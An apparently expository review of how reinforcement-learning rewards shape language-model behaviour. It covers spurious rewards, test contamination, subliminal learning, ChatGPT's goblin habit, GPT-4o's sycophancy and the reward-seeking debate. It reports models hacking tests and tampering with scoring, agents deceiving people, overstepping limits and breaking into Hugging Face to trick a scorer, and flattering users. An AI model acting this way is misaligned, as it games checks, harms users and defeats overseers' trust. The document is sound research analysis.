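Shao and colleagues looked for an explanation in Qwen's behaviour before this training. It wrote its reasoning as Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. When the researchers encouraged code by other means, such as a prompt, accuracy also rose. They concluded that training had amplified a useful behaviour from pretraining, which the other model families lacked or used less well.

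This habit can explain only part of the gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, switching entirely to code would have raised Qwen's accuracy from 49.4% to 60.9%. That 11.5-point increase is about half of what random rewards achieved, so the model must also have become more accurate when it used code, when it didn't, or both.

It is also unclear how random rewards could amplify anything. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. Random rewards push each token's probability up and down equally often. For tokens that are already likely, the upper limit has no effect, but the lower limit still applies. Once such a token's probability falls below the lower limit, clipping blocks further pushes down but still allows pushes up. Likely tokens therefore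 become likelier on balance, whatever the reward.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), it argues that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards. It proposes instead that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right, because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by mistake.

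### Had Qwen already seen the test?

A more damaging objection is that Qwen may have been remembering the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without having seen the whole question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen never completed the question correctly and got only 2% of the answers right. Qwen's pretraining data almost certainly included many of the MATH-500 problems with their solutions.

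If so, random rewards might have helped Qwen to retrieve answers it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes the same explanation and looks for the retrieval inside the network. Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by generating long arithmetic problems that nobody could have already published. Qwen improved steadily on these problems when they rewarded accuracy. With random rewards, its training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and when they rewarded inaccuracy, its performance collapsed. The comparison is imperfect because their reward for accuracy gave partial credit for close answers, which gave the model more information than a right-or-wrong reward would have.

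Wu and colleagues also found that part of the gain on MATH-500 came from the prompt format. Qwen scored much worse when its prompts used the official chat format, which the base model had not been trained on. Much of the apparent learning under random rewards only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without that format.

Shao's results are consistent with the objection. On AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after the models' training data was collected, the rewards other than correctness changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. So if a reward is reported to have improved another model's mathematics, a developer should first ask whether that model had seen the test questions in training. If it had, the improvement may not predict how the reward would affect a model that hadn't.

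### The same answers and the same rewards

Leaked answers don't seem to explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and two saved copies of one model, OLMo-2 7B. One copy was saved at the end of general pretraining, and the other after training on 5 billion more tokens from a selection of higher-quality text. Each copy wrote a set of answers. The researchers gave those answers random rewards, then trained both copies on both sets.

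Here the two learners had exactly the same answers and rewards. Normally, two models with the same reward function write different answers and so receive different rewards. The table gives the average gain over 16 runs, in percentage points.

| Who wrote the answers | Gain of the earlier copy | Gain of the later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later copy | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later copy gained more from both sets. In its best run, training on the earlier copy's answers took it from 13.5% to 80%, while training on the same answers never took the earlier copy above 9.5%. This difference must come from the learners, because nothing else differed. It also counts against the idea that a stronger model gains more only because it writes better answers.

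These gains were erratic. In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues let each copy write its own answers and tested twelve copies from the later stage of training. The average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points in only three of the twelve. Even for the copy with the largest average gain, half of the runs gained little or nothing. Random rewards are a poor training method, but they show how much of an improvement can come from the learner rather than the reward.

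The prompt mattered too. The researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. After training on these prompts with random rewards, the best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no run scored above 23%. The instruction presumably led the model to produce something like mathematical reasoning, which the updates could then strengthen.

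The learner's state matters just as much when the reward is for correct answers. Two of the saved copies each solved 3.5% of the problems before training. After the same training with this reward, the best run of one solved 8.5% and the best run of the other solved 55%.

### Habits that reward can build on

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tried to identify what a model needs before reward can help it. They rewarded Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for correct solutions in the ordinary Countdown game, with no files to tamper with. Both models started with low scores, but by the end of training Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

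The researchers thought the difference between Qwen and Llama came from four habits: checking results, giving up on an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen did all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. This was only a correlation, so they taught Llama the habits by training it to imitate examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

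Gandhi and colleagues tested whether Llama had improved just because it wrote more. They trained other copies on examples with no reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, and these copies still reached only 30% to 35%. Another copy imitated examples that had the right habits but arrived at wrong answers, and it improved as much as the one trained on correct examples. The examples only had to get Llama to check its work and change course, not teach it how to solve the problems. The reward could then strengthen these habits whenever they led to a solution.

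Whether the reward preserved a habit depended partly on which other habits Llama had learned from the examples. When it had learned all four, training with the reward increased checking and changing course but reduced the other two. Either of those two survived, though, if the examples had paired it only with changing course.

Gandhi and colleagues also pretrained Llama further on mathematical web text that they had selected for these habits. The text wasn't about Countdown, but Llama again caught up with Qwen. An unplanned difference in pretraining text could therefore determine which of two models benefits from a reward. These experiments used small models and one game, so the four habits may matter less elsewhere.

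The hacks in *Countdown-Code* arose in much the same way. In both cases, a fairly small number of examples introduced a behaviour, and reinforcement learning then made it common. For Llama-3.2-3B, the behaviour could be either changing course or cheating, depending on which examples it had imitated. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced little of either.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

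Anyone who read o4-mini's examples closely could have found the hacks and removed them. Any model that could imitate text could also have learned the hacks from those examples, and the models that did came from different companies than o4-mini. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs have no visible connection to the trait.

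*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers test for subliminal learning. They tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They use software to discard any output that contains anything else, then train a second model, the student, to imitate the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers "cat". Cloud and colleagues saw this reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The effect generally did not appear when the teacher and student started from different models.

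Some simple mathematics suggests why a shared starting point would matter. Suppose that rewards have given the teacher a trait by changing its weights by a small amount d, and that the student still has the weights from which the teacher started. For a number prompt x, the teacher's logit for some number differs from the student's by about d · ∇z(x), where ∇z(x) lists how sensitive the logit is to each weight. Training the student to close this gap changes its weights by

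α [d · ∇z(x)] ∇z(x)

The inner product of this change with d measures how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

α [d · ∇z(x)]²

Because a square can't be negative, no example moves the student away from the teacher when the steps are small, whatever the example is about. The most direct way for the student to match the teacher's numbers is to repeat part of the change that produced the trait. If the student started with different weights, d is no longer the gap between the two models, and the argument fails.

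The argument is about weights, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will pass to the student. Nief and colleagues found that a shared starting model often isn't enough. Traits didn't pass when they trained all of the student's weights. With LoRA, traits passed only when the addition to the weights was neither too small nor too large. The best setting for its size was 8 for a liking for cats and 64 for a liking for eagles. They saw the effect in Qwen and Gemma models, but not in Llama 3.1.

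The effect also depended on the prompt. At the most effective setting, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training. Without that introduction, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not much above the 8.9% for a model with no such training. Nief and colleagues suppressed most of the effect by switching off the trained addition at a single word of the introduction, the model's own name.

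Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile. This may not be true of the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues saw the strongest effects, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Nief and colleagues' experiments also used a prompt to give the teacher its trait, and most of them involved favourite animals, so they don't establish that a habit learned from reward, such as reward hacking, would pass to a student in the same way.

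A developer who trains one model on another's outputs needs different precautions for the two routes. Removing the visible hacks was enough in *Countdown-Code*, where the teacher and students were unrelated. If the teacher and student share a starting model, the student might still pick up some of the teacher's tendencies even when the content is perfectly filtered. Starting the student from a different model would be a better safeguard against that, but it would not stop the student from imitating a hack the filter missed.

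### Finding out about a new learner

Before relying on another model's history, a developer can sample answers from the new model and count how often it already produces the behaviour. The sample has to be large, because a model that hacks once in 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of showing no hacks in 1,000. The developer would need about 30,000 answers without a hack to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. In *Countdown-Code*, each model wrote well over 100,000 answers during reinforcement learning, so a model that hacked at that rate would probably produce at least ten hacks for the software to reward.

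The effect those hacks would have depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. If the other seven answers in a group also pass the test, a hack has an advantage of zero. The developer therefore needs to know how well the new model can do the task, particularly on the problems where it is most likely to hack. A model too weak to produce the hack is also safe, as *Checking the Checkers* notes, but it may stop being safe as it improves.

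Even these two rates may not be enough. Success rate alone would not have distinguished the two copies of OLMo-2 that scored 3.5%. A short trial with the intended reward tests the new learner more directly, but it can miss hacking that starts late. In *Countdown-Code*, the Qwen3 models took longer than others to start hacking.

When a model has learned from another model's outputs, the developer also has to know which model wrote them, what filter they passed and whether the two models share a starting point. The reward history of the model that wrote the outputs doesn't show what filter they passed. All of o4-mini's 15,599 examples had passed the test, so a record of its rewards on that test would have shown the same score for the hacks and the honest solutions.

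## What developers and evaluators have observed in deployed models

In an experiment, researchers choose a reward and then look for its effects, but the developers of a released model often notice a strange behaviour first and then have to work out which reward, if any, produced it. Their reports cover systems that hundreds of millions of people use, a scale no experiment can match. But nobody designed these events as tests, so readers have to separate what the developers measured from what they concluded.

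### The goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case is a verbal habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked them to check for those too. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

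This didn't seem alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and goblin mentions were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which made goblins about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. A personality works through a system prompt, text that the software places before the conversation, and the Nerdy prompt asked for "playful use of language". A model might mention goblins whenever somebody asks it to be playful, so these figures alone don't show that a reward was involved.

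OpenAI audited the reward by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same problems during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same problem makes this fairly good evidence that the reward favoured such answers, but it doesn't establish that the reward responded to the words themselves, since those answers may also have been livelier in other ways. This makes little difference for training, because the update strengthens every token of a high-scoring answer, including these words.

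The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, so the audit couldn't explain why goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions in samples with and without the prompt during training. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For a rare word, equal proportional increases mean nearly equal changes in the logit. For example, a rise from 1% to 4% adds about 1.4 to the logit, and so does a rise from 0.01% to 0.04%, although the second is a hundred times smaller in percentage points. The overlap between the two conditions, in the sense used earlier for a simple learner, was therefore close to 1.

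OpenAI measured both increases but inferred that one had caused the other. Some other reward might also have favoured creatures in ordinary conversations. Training a second copy without the Nerdy reward would be the usual way to check, but OpenAI reports no such comparison. The account also does not explain why the model first wrote about goblins, which it must have done before any reward could strengthen the habit. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

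The last part of the explanation is a feedback loop. Developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a habit that reward made common can enter the next round of training as text to imitate. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that the models were overusing raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company had retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which mentions dropped in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never shipped with that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even excluding Nerdy users.

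GPT-5.5 may have picked up the habit from copied text, and *Countdown-Code* showed that a small share of copied examples can be enough. But GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause, so it may also have received the Nerdy reward, although its users could never select that personality. OpenAI measured the creature words in the data and their increase in the model, but the causal connection between the two is again an inference.

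By then it was too late to change GPT-5.5's training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, was never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were unambiguously relevant. An instruction like this can hide the habit, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

### The same habit in a controlled experiment

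The goblins led to a laboratory study, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trained two small open models to imitate answers that always contained the word "goblin". The researchers trained each copy under a single system prompt, then counted goblins under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under that prompt and 51% under the others. When the training prompt cast the model as a playful mentor, the gap between the training prompt and the others was 62 percentage points, so the habit was mostly confined to the training prompt.

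This result may be closer to what happened in ChatGPT than it seems. The Nerdy prompt also described a playful mentor, but goblins still appeared in answers given without it. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in percentage points, and by that measure most of ChatGPT's goblins also appeared under the Nerdy prompt. Goblins in one answer in a thousand are hard to detect in a laboratory, but easy to notice in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The training also differed, because the experiment had the model imitate examples that all contained a goblin, while the Nerdy reward only favoured some answers over others.

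Earlier training also affected the spread. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins with no system prompt, then trained it further on goblins under other prompts. The average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Some of this drop is expected because the first round had already taught the habit everywhere. But the first round also made a different behaviour spread further. When the second round taught sycophancy, the gap was 7.4 points after goblin training and 20.7 without it. If the same thing happens in large models, goblins in OpenAI's general fine-tuning data could have made the effects of later rewards under the Nerdy prompt spread further, although nobody has tested this on ChatGPT.

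The study also provides a measurement that predicts, before training starts, how behaviour will spread, which the experiments on spread between tasks lacked. Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity under each prompt and calculated how far it was from the average with no system prompt. They then trained 120 models on four behaviours under 15 prompts. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama. They recommend using the distance only to rank prompts, since it doesn't predict how far any particular behaviour will spread.

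Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment with real rewards. Under a programmer prompt, Qwen3-4B learned to cheat on coding problems that had a faulty test. It then cheated 50% of the time under that prompt and 54% under one that forbade cheating. When they added a penalty for any change in how the model answered with no system prompt, cheating fell to at most 0.2% under all four prompts they tried, and the model solved nearly as many problems as before. Adding this penalty when training with the Nerdy reward might have confined the mentions of goblins to the Nerdy personality, or prevented them altogether.

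### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI had to search for the reward behind the goblins, but in an earlier case it knew where to look because it had just changed the rewards. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users quickly complained that the model flattered them absurdly. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

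OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives a fuller explanation. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

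Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer totals 0.94 and the flattering one 0.63. If each signal has half the weight, the totals are 0.70 and 0.75, so training strengthens the flattery. The flattering answer scores higher once user feedback has more than about 44% of the weight. Someone who knew only that users reward flattery would have predicted more of it at any weight, and would have been wrong below that threshold.

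OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It did not report testing this by retraining the model without the thumbs reward. The explanation is plausible because people tend to like being agreed with, but only the change in the rewards is known.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, agree that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. But they report that the version OpenAI restored, which dated from March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. If so, a reward introduced in April can explain why the flattery got worse but not why it began.

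The two accounts also differ on what the staff knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some said the model felt slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. An outsider who had only OpenAI's account would not have known there was anything to question.

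The company had no automated tests that tracked sycophancy before the release. It tried the update on a small share of users, who liked it and, according to four employees, came back more often. This trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because it measured whether users were pleased, and training had just put more weight on pleasing them.

### Cheating on evaluators' tests

Outside evaluators can observe a model's behaviour without relying on the developer, but they seldom know what the developer rewarded. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well advanced AI systems carry out long tasks, had early access to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. According to the system card for o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025), METR detected attempted reward hacking in roughly 1% of runs, but the rate varied widely. When asked to make a program run faster, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

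METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes reward hacking to misalignment. METR used automated checks of the models' written reasoning and concluded that the models know users don't want them to cheat and do it anyway. If this is right, misunderstood instructions aren't the cause, and explaining the task more clearly may not help much.

That explanation concerns what the models know and doesn't identify a reward that might have led them to hack. One plausible cause is training on tasks with faulty automatic checks, which would sometimes reward cheating. But hacking in a released model doesn't prove that its developer ever rewarded a hack, since GPT-4o-mini came to hack more after training only on honest answers.

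METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment also considered the incentives that training created. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. This pattern would be expected if training rewards apparent success, but it might also appear in a model that had learned from pretraining text how people behave under pressure.

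The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 incidents, which came from published system cards, companies' private reports and METR's own tests. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident, so the count can't be turned into a rate.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that when the agents gave a reason for this in their reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it.

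### From a behaviour back to a reward

These cases have consequences that laboratory results lack. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. Nobody can attribute those crises to a particular reward, or even to a particular update. In the goblin case, only people at the company that designed the reward could examine it, so outsiders can count goblins in ChatGPT's answers but can't check the 76.2% figure.

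The published cases are also probably an unusual sample. Staff noticed the overuse of "goblin" because the word is rare and easy to count, and because one researcher thought to count it. A reward that made a model slightly too confident would not produce such a distinctive word, and a developer might never connect the overconfidence to the reward.

Even with full honesty, inferring a reward from a behaviour is harder than predicting a behaviour from a reward. Suppose that a developer's rewards favour 50 out of 1,000 possible verbal habits and that 40 of those 50 become common, while one in ten of the other 950, or 95, becomes common for some other reason. Someone who knows which habits the rewards favour and predicts that each will become common is right 80% of the time. Someone who notices a common habit and attributes it to a reward is right in 40 cases out of 135, or about 30%. Both inferences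 use the same facts, but the second is less reliable because the habit could have come from pretraining, from another model's outputs, or from a reward for something that merely accompanied it.

An audit like OpenAI's helps a great deal. If it flags 90% of the habits that the rewards favour and 10% of the rest, then about 79% of the habits that are both common and flagged were favoured. Even then, the reward may not be the cause, because at the one-in-ten rate about 5 of the 40 favoured habits would have become common anyway.

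Forward predictions fail too. OpenAI knew from the start what the Nerdy reward was for but didn't foresee the goblins, because it didn't know which answers the reward would score highest. But a developer can test a forward prediction by training two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without. To test a diagnosis, the developer has to repeat part of the original training with the suspected cause removed, which researchers call an ablation.

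According to The Decoder, METR has asked for independent researchers to be able to investigate serious incidents by running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough investigations would include ablations, and METR accepts that a full one could take weeks or months. In the goblin case, an ablation would mean training one model without the Nerdy reward and another without the creature words in its fine-tuning data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so if its later models stop mentioning goblins, that won't show which change was responsible.

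## Does a rewarded system come to pursue reward?

Textbooks present a reinforcement learner as an agent that tries to get as much reward as it can. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto define the subject as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". They also state the reward hypothesis, that having any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a signal. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) went further in *Reward is Enough* and proposed that the pursuit of reward could account for intelligence itself. For example, a squirrel that maximises its food has to learn to see, climb, plan ahead and remember where it buried its nuts.

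If trained systems try to maximise reward, a clever one might abandon its task and take control of whatever produces the reward. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. The textbook definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply that this will happen, because it describes what the training algorithm increases, not what the trained network is trying to do, if anything.

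### What training favours and what the system wants

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) introduces terms for part of this gap. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would tend to learn it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does it. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward depends on how clean the floor looks through a camera. The incentive to cover the lens with a picture of a clean floor is present from the start, but a robot that never happens to do so will not pursue it.

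A system can even follow such an incentive without having reward as a goal. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two small language models do tasks and grade their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward. They proved that a model then always maximises its reward by giving itself full marks, since an honest grade is lower whenever the work is imperfect. On a summarising task, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. In another condition, the model graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward. Its grades still exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they did affect the reward, so part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence.

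Africa and Ting call this result wireheading. But the training rewarded high grades directly, so the update formula explains the result without assuming a motive, and a network with no concept of reward could have learned the same behaviour. A better test of motive is to have the system choose between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward. For example, a robot that pursues clean floors should still clean when the camera used to reward it is off.

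de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, points out that reward has two jobs in the textbook agent. It provides the signal that updates the learner, and it is also the quantity the learner aims at. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained with the signal also acquires the aim.

### The case that reward need not become a goal

In 2022, an alignment researcher argued in an influential essay that a rewarded system generally doesn't come to pursue reward. He imagined a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations behind the action. While the robot is tidying up, its network is presumably processing the things in front of it, using rules such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it", so the update strengthens those rules. The update doesn't create thoughts about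 the button, and it can't strengthen such thoughts unless the network already has them.

If the robot later becomes clever enough to work out what the button does, it could seize the button and press it all day. But that would train it to care about pressing buttons, and the rubbish would pile up. A robot that cares about tidying therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as someone who loves their family has a reason not to try heroin. It might still want to control the button to stop anyone changing its aims, but that is a different motive from wanting reward. The convergence theorems don't imply that it will press the button either, because they assume a learner that tries everything.

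One objection is that the robot might think "if I put this away, I'll get a reward", and the update would strengthen that thought along with the others. The essay's reply is that in a blue room, the robot might equally think "if I put this away, the wall will be blue", and nobody worries about training a robot to care about blue walls. This reply works only if, when training begins, the robot is as unlikely to think about reward as about walls.

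Another researcher restated the argument in terms of selection, saying that training is more like breeding from the dogs that sit than giving a dog biscuits for sitting. The training software uses the reward only to adjust the model's weights, so the model never receives it. If the model had experiences, it would repeatedly wake with no memories, act for a while and lose consciousness, with slightly different inclinations each time.

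Readers found problems with both halves of the comparison. Describing training as selection suggests that it picks the best of all possible networks, but each update moves only to nearby weights, so training may never reach an excellent policy if the policies closest to it do badly. The biscuit doesn't reach the dog's brain either; its taste sets off signals that alter connections there, much as the software alters a network's weights. The dog still differs in that it can remember earlier biscuits and expect another, while a network's only record of earlier episodes is what the updates left in its weights.

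### Selection for whatever accompanies the reward

People who expect reward-seeking often argue that training keeps whatever earns the most reward, so it must eventually produce a system that aims at reward. One essay replies that the same argument fails for evolution. Evolution favoured whatever left the most descendants, but it produced people who want food, sex and company, and who mostly don't try to maximise their descendants. If something else always accompanies the reward, training favours the pursuit of that thing as strongly as it favours the pursuit of reward.

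The best-known demonstration comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end. The agents still played competently but pursued the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

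CoinRun fits both the view that rewards select behaviour and the view that they act as incentives, though it is often cited as evidence for the first and against the second. If a trainer gives a dog a biscuit for putting its paw on the right answer to a sum, and every answer happens to be six, the dog will learn to put its paw on the six, whether it is trying to get biscuits or just has a strengthened habit. The CoinRun agents also saw the game but not their rewards, so they had little chance to learn to seek reward as such.

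Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe a case that is more informative because the agent could observe its rewards. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do this by following an expert. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could see that it was losing points. An agent that pursued reward would have tried something else.

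These agents were far simpler than current language models, and the experiments show only that reward-seeking is not inevitable. They can't show that it is unlikely, because a system that seeks reward also earns it. Reward-seeking is also harder to train away than other misguided policies. A developer can correct the CoinRun agents by moving the coin during training, so that running to the right no longer earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that no such correction works on a model that figures out what the grader will reward and does it. That model will do whatever the developer decides to reward, so training has nothing to penalise.

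### Learners that use information about reward

Critics of the essay objected that many learners do represent reward. Some algorithms train a value function to predict future reward, and it often shares most of its weights with the policy. The policy can then use what the network learns about reward to choose actions. This weakens the claim that the policy has no contact with reward, but a network can represent something without aiming at it, just as a weather forecaster can think about rain without trying to cause it.

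Planning systems are a harder case for the essay. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, explores sequences of moves and prefers those with the highest estimated chance of winning, so predicted reward is its target by design. The target is arguably the program's own estimate, which may be wrong, but a planner with accurate estimates will behave much like the textbook agent. The essay limits its main argument to methods without this kind of planning. It also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would take over its reward channel, but dismisses this as having no practical relevance.

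The argument may fail even with this restriction, because a training method that does no planning can produce a system that plans. One critic's example is a choice between two levers. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to choose the left lever because it gives reward, and it goes on choosing left forever even if someone swaps the levers after training ends. Suppose instead that the network has a memory and sees the rewards it has received so far, and that the levers are swapped from time to time during training. Its weights are fixed after training, but when the left lever stops giving reward, the network tries it a few more times and then changes to the right.

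Suppose the left lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and that before a run of failures there is a 1 in 500 chance that someone has swapped them. A failure on the left is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The probability of a swap is 34% after four failures in a row and 67% after five. A network that changes levers at about that point will get the most reward, so REINFORCE strengthens whatever computation makes it switch then.

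The network with a memory passes a version of the devaluation test used on rats, because its choice depends on how much reward the lever now gives. But it may be using the record of rewards only as information about the levers. Testing whether it pursues high numbers in the record itself would require letting it edit the record.

The same question arises for people. We plan, and our brains learn from reward signals, yet many of us would refuse to enter a machine that gave us perfect simulated experiences, and some people die for others. One critic thinks people do pursue reward but are bad at it, so a more capable planner would pursue it more strictly. de Font-Reaulx proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about how good things are, much as signals from the retina are evidence about how far away things are. Someone who knows that a drug produces the signal without the good can discount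 the signal, as we discount an optical illusion. We can also revise what we want without any new reward signal, such as when we want a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories. An artificial agent of this kind would have no reason to wirehead, since it would only be misleading itself. However, his proposal is about natural minds, and nobody has shown that training gives a language model this structure.

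### What the essay's author still claims

The objection about pretraining weakened the original argument most. The robot in the essay starts with no concept of reward, but a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and scheming AI before it receives its first reward. It may therefore already have thoughts about reward that the update can strengthen. The author noted in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case. He has since withdrawn his argument that reward-seeking would have to start early in training, when systems have no concept of reward.

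He now separates three claims. He still holds that reward is not by definition a trained system's goal, and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals. Third, he predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce systems that primarily try to increase the reward signal. He thinks the evidence so far supports this prediction, but he is less confident in it than he was. Besides the point about pretraining, he suspects that models have absorbed the stereotype of the reward-obsessed AI and may act it out, and that it would be easy to make a model prioritise reward by telling it to.

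He also argues that reward hacking does not refute his view. A model that writes a special case to pass a faulty test has found an unintended way to meet the specification, which is different from wanting reward for its own sake. Even a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may just mean "to do well", or may be imitating text about AI, or may want the reward as a means to something else. He supports his prediction by citing how rarely the model in Denison and colleagues' experiment tampered with its reward. However, the control never tampered, so the training had some effect.

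He has said that to prove him wrong, someone would have to publish a credible case of a system that, in varied settings, chooses reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time. The tendency would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that teach it. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored scores or deceiving whatever assigns them. He also predicts that no such result will hold up in a model that has never read about AI, or in one from which researchers have removed stereotypes about AI.

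A prediction this specific is useful, but the condition about influencing the signal makes it hard to refute. A model might choose every action according to what it thinks the grader will reward, at the expense of what its users want, without ever interfering with the grader. Most people would say this model pursues reward, but it wouldn't count under that condition.

### When training might favour reward-seeking

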